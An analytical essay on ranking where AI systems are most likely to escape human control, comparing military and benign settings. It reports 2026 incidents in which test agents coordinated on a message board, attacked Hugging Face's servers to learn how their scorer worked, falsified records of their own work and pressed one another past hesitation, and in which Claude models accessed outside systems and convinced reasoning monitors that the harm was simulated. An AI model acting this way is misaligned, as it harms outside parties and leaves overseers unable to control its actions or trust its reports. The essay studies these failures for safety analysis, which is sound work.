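Scharre defines risk as the probability and the consequences of losing control. For the consequences he uses "damage potential", the harm a failing system could do before a person can correct it. This depends on how dangerous the task is, how fast the system acts, how long correction takes and how much ammunition the system carries. Identical systems probably share the same flaw, so he adds up the damage across all of them. A rough formula is

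$$\text{damage potential} = N \times h \times \min(r\,t,\; M)$$

where $N$ is the number of identical systems, $h$ the harm per action, $r$ the number of actions per minute, $t$ the minutes until somebody intervenes and $M$ the number of actions the system can take before it runs out of ammunition.

A launcher with 16 missiles might start firing at friendly aircraft, one missile every 30 seconds. It will have fired 4 missiles if an operator halts it after two minutes, but it will fire all 16 if nobody can halt it. If 20 launchers share the flaw, the totals are 80 and 320. A human who can't prevent the first mistake may therefore still prevent most of the damage.

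Scharre considers war especially dangerous because a weapon always has an opponent who wants it to fail, whereas everyone involved in running a nuclear power plant wants it to operate safely. War also has no outside authority that can pause a battle while both sides find out what went wrong. Stock exchanges, by contrast, have circuit breakers that halt trading when prices fall too fast, and on one day in August 2015 they tripped more than 1,000 times.

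Eckersley, writing for EFF, thought people could generally recover from cascading failures in finance and communications. In 2016, for example, malicious software called Mirai took over home routers and security cameras and used them to disrupt services such as PayPal and GitHub, which came back after about two hours each time. He thought people might not be able to recover from a cascading failure in systems that select targets or respond to incoming missiles. He advised armies to keep machine learning away from any input that an enemy can influence, and to use it for work such as logistics and repairs.

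Richard Danzig, in CNAS's *Technology Roulette* (2018), predicts that the United States will sometimes lose control of the military technologies it creates, through accidents, unforeseen interactions and sabotage. Military superiority may deter an attack, he argues, but it can't deter an accident. Rivals also copy new weapons quickly, and he expects many of them to spend less on safety. (CNAS, the Center for a New American Security, is the think tank that also published Scharre's paper.)

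These arguments give good reason to think that the worst military failures would be exceptionally harmful and hard to reverse. They are much less useful for judging where a loss of control is most likely. Scharre compares autonomous weapons with weapons that need a person's approval for each target, but doesn't compare armies with hospitals or software companies. Two of Danzig's three causes, accidents and unforeseen interactions, don't require an adversary. He also thinks nobody can reliably estimate the risks, which would make them hard to rank.

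Comiter lists the military as one of five areas most immediately exposed to attacks on AI, along with content filters, law enforcement, jobs that AI takes over from people, and civil society. He doesn't rank them. He chose them because adversaries might attack AI systems there, so the list leaves out places where a system might go wrong by itself, such as the laboratory of the company that built it.

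### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models, running as agents, could find and exploit security flaws. The agents had fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products, and the company had meant to keep them off the internet and isolated from one another. Instead, they attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes what they did as "dangerous actions that no human directed".

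Wijk and Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research examined the agents' messages and reasoning records in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that about 1,200 agents had used an improvised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of these agents joined the attack. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

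Most of the agents that started looking for a way to cheat had received impossible tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. The agents looked for a general way to trick the program that scored them. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. The agents expected the program to check whether they had obtained their answers legitimately, but OpenAI's version didn't. The attack didn't improve their scores because they already had answers that the program would have accepted.

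OpenAI had several chances to discover the problem earlier. The dates in the table come from its own account and from Axios.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 12 | During training, an agent leaves a note for other agents |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alarm, and staff let the evaluation continue |
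| July 5 | OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage, then makes repairs and resumes testing |
| July 8 | Agents set up a new message board |
| July 11 | The main attack on Hugging Face begins |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| July 19–20 | An alert leads OpenAI to the agents' activity, and it makes the connection to Hugging Face |

The alert came 68 days after the first note and eight days after the main attack began. People at OpenAI had noticed parts of the problem, but those in charge of the response in early July didn't know what their colleagues had seen in May. Under a definition based on whether anyone noticed in time to act, this counts as a miss. The attack wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on July 12, a week before OpenAI understood what had happened. The end of those runs had an effect similar to a weapon running out of ammunition.

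The agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own work, because they expected the scoring program to read them. They succeeded, on a small scale, in parts of about 7% of the records that Wijk and colleagues evaluated. So even operators without enemies can't assume that their system isn't hiding its failures.

The three investigators had only six days on OpenAI's premises and used AI agents they describe as often unreliable for much of the reading, so their counts are approximate. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, though they say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. Still, the basic course of events agrees with OpenAI's own account.

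OpenAI attributes the behaviour partly to training. Agents in one training run increasingly probed parts of the system they weren't supposed to use, and sometimes received a reward after doing so. Researchers call this reward hacking, or getting a high score in a way the designers didn't intend. Eckersley warned armies about it in 2018, using the example of a simulated speedboat that circled to collect points instead of finishing its race. OpenAI, which illustrates its account with a similar boat, found the problem in its own tests.

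A failure that starts without an adversary may let one influence the system, so a takeover and a system acting on its own are not always separate cases. An agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's system, reasoning that it should not do unauthorised harm. Another agent then told it to go ahead and gave it a six-minute deadline. OpenAI found that agents did not consistently distrust goals that came from other agents. An outsider who could post on such a message board could presumably have influenced them too.

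### The incidents at Anthropic

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Both Anthropic and the firm that built the tests believed that the models had no internet connection, and the models' instructions said so, but a setup error had left them connected.

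Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found harmful access in six of them, or about one in 23,500. The earliest of the three incidents dated from April, and the company found them all on July 23 and 24. The two organisations it had managed to reach by then hadn't noticed anything. The Office of Rep. Casar, in the US Congress, objected in a letter that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggests its own systems would have caught the incidents. Without OpenAI's disclosure, the incidents might have gone undetected much longer.

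The review had also missed a batch of runs. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, that had gone unnoticed since January. The company then scanned about 481 million records of its models' work and found no other case as serious. The four incidents involved seven harmful runs, one more than the first review had found.

Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, since the models had said they were in a simulation. It withdrew that explanation in a later assessment and now attributes the behaviour to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue its task. Researchers replayed parts of the most worrying run, which involved Claude Mythos 5, with stronger signs that the systems were real. The model acknowledged possible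 harm more often but mostly went ahead, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

The same reasoning could mislead a monitor. Anthropic tested new programs that look for sabotage and recklessness in a model's written reasoning. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to classify the harm as simulated. Other monitors, which can block an action as it happens, reliably caught this kind of behaviour. In an artificial version of the incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic doesn't know how well these figures predict behaviour on real systems.

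A misconfigured connection can't explain every case. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a UK AI Security Institute test in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet after the testers had deliberately given it access. OpenAI also learned in August that its agents had accessed a Medicare portal without authorisation in June.

### How much these incidents count against the military ranking

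No outside adversary induced these failures, so they are evidence that an AI system can act against its operators' intentions, harm strangers and go unnoticed for weeks or months even in a benign setting. They also weaken the case for using adversarial pressure to predict where people will lose control of AI. A ranking of settings by how much adversaries multiply the risk of failure would have put AI companies' internal tests near the bottom.

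But a laboratory that tests cyberattacks isn't much like an office or a hospital. Except in the Medicare case, about which less is known, the models had been told to break into something, and the testers had removed safeguards to measure what the models could do. Anthropic considers this behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to carry out a cyberattack. A military unit that attacks enemy networks would give its agents similar instructions, so the incidents may be a better guide to that unit than to most benign settings.

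The number of known incidents doesn't show which setting is riskier either. Five or six public cases come from laboratories and none from armies, but that could reflect a difference in what they publish. OpenAI and Anthropic published their incidents, partly because an outside company had already reported one attack, while armies would probably keep a similar accident secret.

### Ranking two settings

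A hypothetical example shows why the multiplier can't produce a ranking by itself. A system in a hostile setting handles 1,000 uses, of which 2% end in a harmful failure, and the operators miss half of the failures. The same system in a benign setting handles a million uses, of which 0.01% end in a harmful failure, and the operators miss a fifth. The unnoticed failures are

$$\text{hostile: } 1{,}000 \times 0.02 \times 0.5 = 10$$

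$$\text{benign: } 1{,}000{,}000 \times 0.0001 \times 0.2 = 20$$

The failure multiplier is 200, and operators in the hostile setting miss a larger share of failures. Yet the benign setting has twice as many unnoticed failures, 20 compared with 10, because people use the system there a thousand times as often. The hostile setting ranks first if each hostile failure does more than twice the harm of a benign one. If each does ten times the harm, for example, the 10 hostile failures count as much as 100 benign ones.

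This calculation ignores failures that people notice. That is reasonable when they can undo the damage, such as by refunding a payment, but not when the failure has killed someone. The table measures harm in units of one failure in the benign setting and assumes that people there can undo every failure they notice.

| Assumption about hostile failures | Harm, hostile setting | Harm, benign setting |
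|---|---|---|
| As harmful as benign ones, and people can undo those they notice | 10 | 20 |
| As harmful as benign ones, but nobody can undo any | 20 | 20 |
| Ten times as harmful, and people can undo those they notice | 100 | 20 |
| Ten times as harmful, and nobody can undo any | 200 | 20 |

Making hostile failures irreversible doubles the harm in that setting, from 10 to 20 or from 100 to 200, because the 10 failures that the operators noticed now count too. Severity has a larger effect only because the example assumes a factor of ten. In practice, severity is probably the hardest number to agree on, since whoever does the ranking has to compare, say, a wrong medical score with a missile fired at a friendly aircraft.

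A person who can stop the system also changes the result. Suppose an officer in the hostile setting has to approve every action and blocks nine out of ten failures before they do harm. Two of the 20 failures get through, and the operators miss one of them. If the missed failure does ten times the harm of a benign failure, the total is 10, and the benign setting ranks first again. If nobody can undo either failure, the total is 20 and the two settings tie.

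A useful ranking therefore needs at least four things besides the multiplier: the number of uses, the harm each failure does, how much of that harm people can undo, and whether a person can stop the system before the harm spreads. Scharre's damage potential covers severity and human override well. It includes the number of identical weapons operating at the same time, but not the very large number of small decisions that civilian systems make, which can make a benign setting riskier overall than a hostile one.

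On these criteria, military use arguably ranks first for severity and irreversibility. A weapon that fires without a person's approval and that nobody can recall would probably rank above almost any civilian system, even if it were rarely used, but an army's software for ordering spare parts would not. Because "military" covers both, it makes more sense to rank particular uses than whole sectors.

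### Whether closer guarding changes the order

One objection to ranking military settings as the riskiest is that people guard a system more closely when they expect trouble. The Arms Control Association's *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’* notes that the risk of weapons killing friendly troops at machine speed gives armies a reason to keep people involved as a fail-safe. Armies would have this reason even if they cared only about their own soldiers.

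People have prevented harm this way. In April 1999, the crew of an American fighter was guiding a weapon towards a suspected radar site in Serbia when the picture sharpened and showed what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, they steered the weapon into an empty field. In the Patriot accidents of 2003, the people overseeing the system did not prevent the mistaken shots, but they quickly regained control. Scharre argues that a fully autonomous version could have shot down many more friendly aircraft.

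The 2026 incidents offer some support for the same reply, because they happened where the companies had relaxed their safeguards. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the safeguards in its public products would have detected the attack. Anthropic reports that the filters on one of its released models would have blocked the three main incidents. These are the companies' own assessments, made after they knew what to look for. Still, both companies had relied on isolating the test environments, and they had few other safeguards in place when that failed.

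The reply is weak because a person needs time to intervene. Danzig thinks keeping people involved is "of little and declining benefit" with new military technologies. Scharre is more hopeful, but compares a human supervising very fast trading software to an inattentive driver in a self-driving car at motorway speed, who has a steering wheel but no real control. He notes that people could improve on a chess computer's play when they had time to think, but added nothing in games with only 30 to 60 seconds per move. An army under missile attack may have less time than that, and an enemy who jams the radio link can stop the human from intervening at all.

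Close guarding also tends to focus on a particular threat. A network team that watches for foreign intruders may not recognise a problem that begins with its own agents, just as OpenAI's staff saw an alarm on June 27 and let the evaluation continue. And an army that wants agents to attack enemy networks can't use safeguards that block every cyberattack. It would have to rely on the agents to attack only the targets it chose, which the agents in several of the 2026 tests failed to do.
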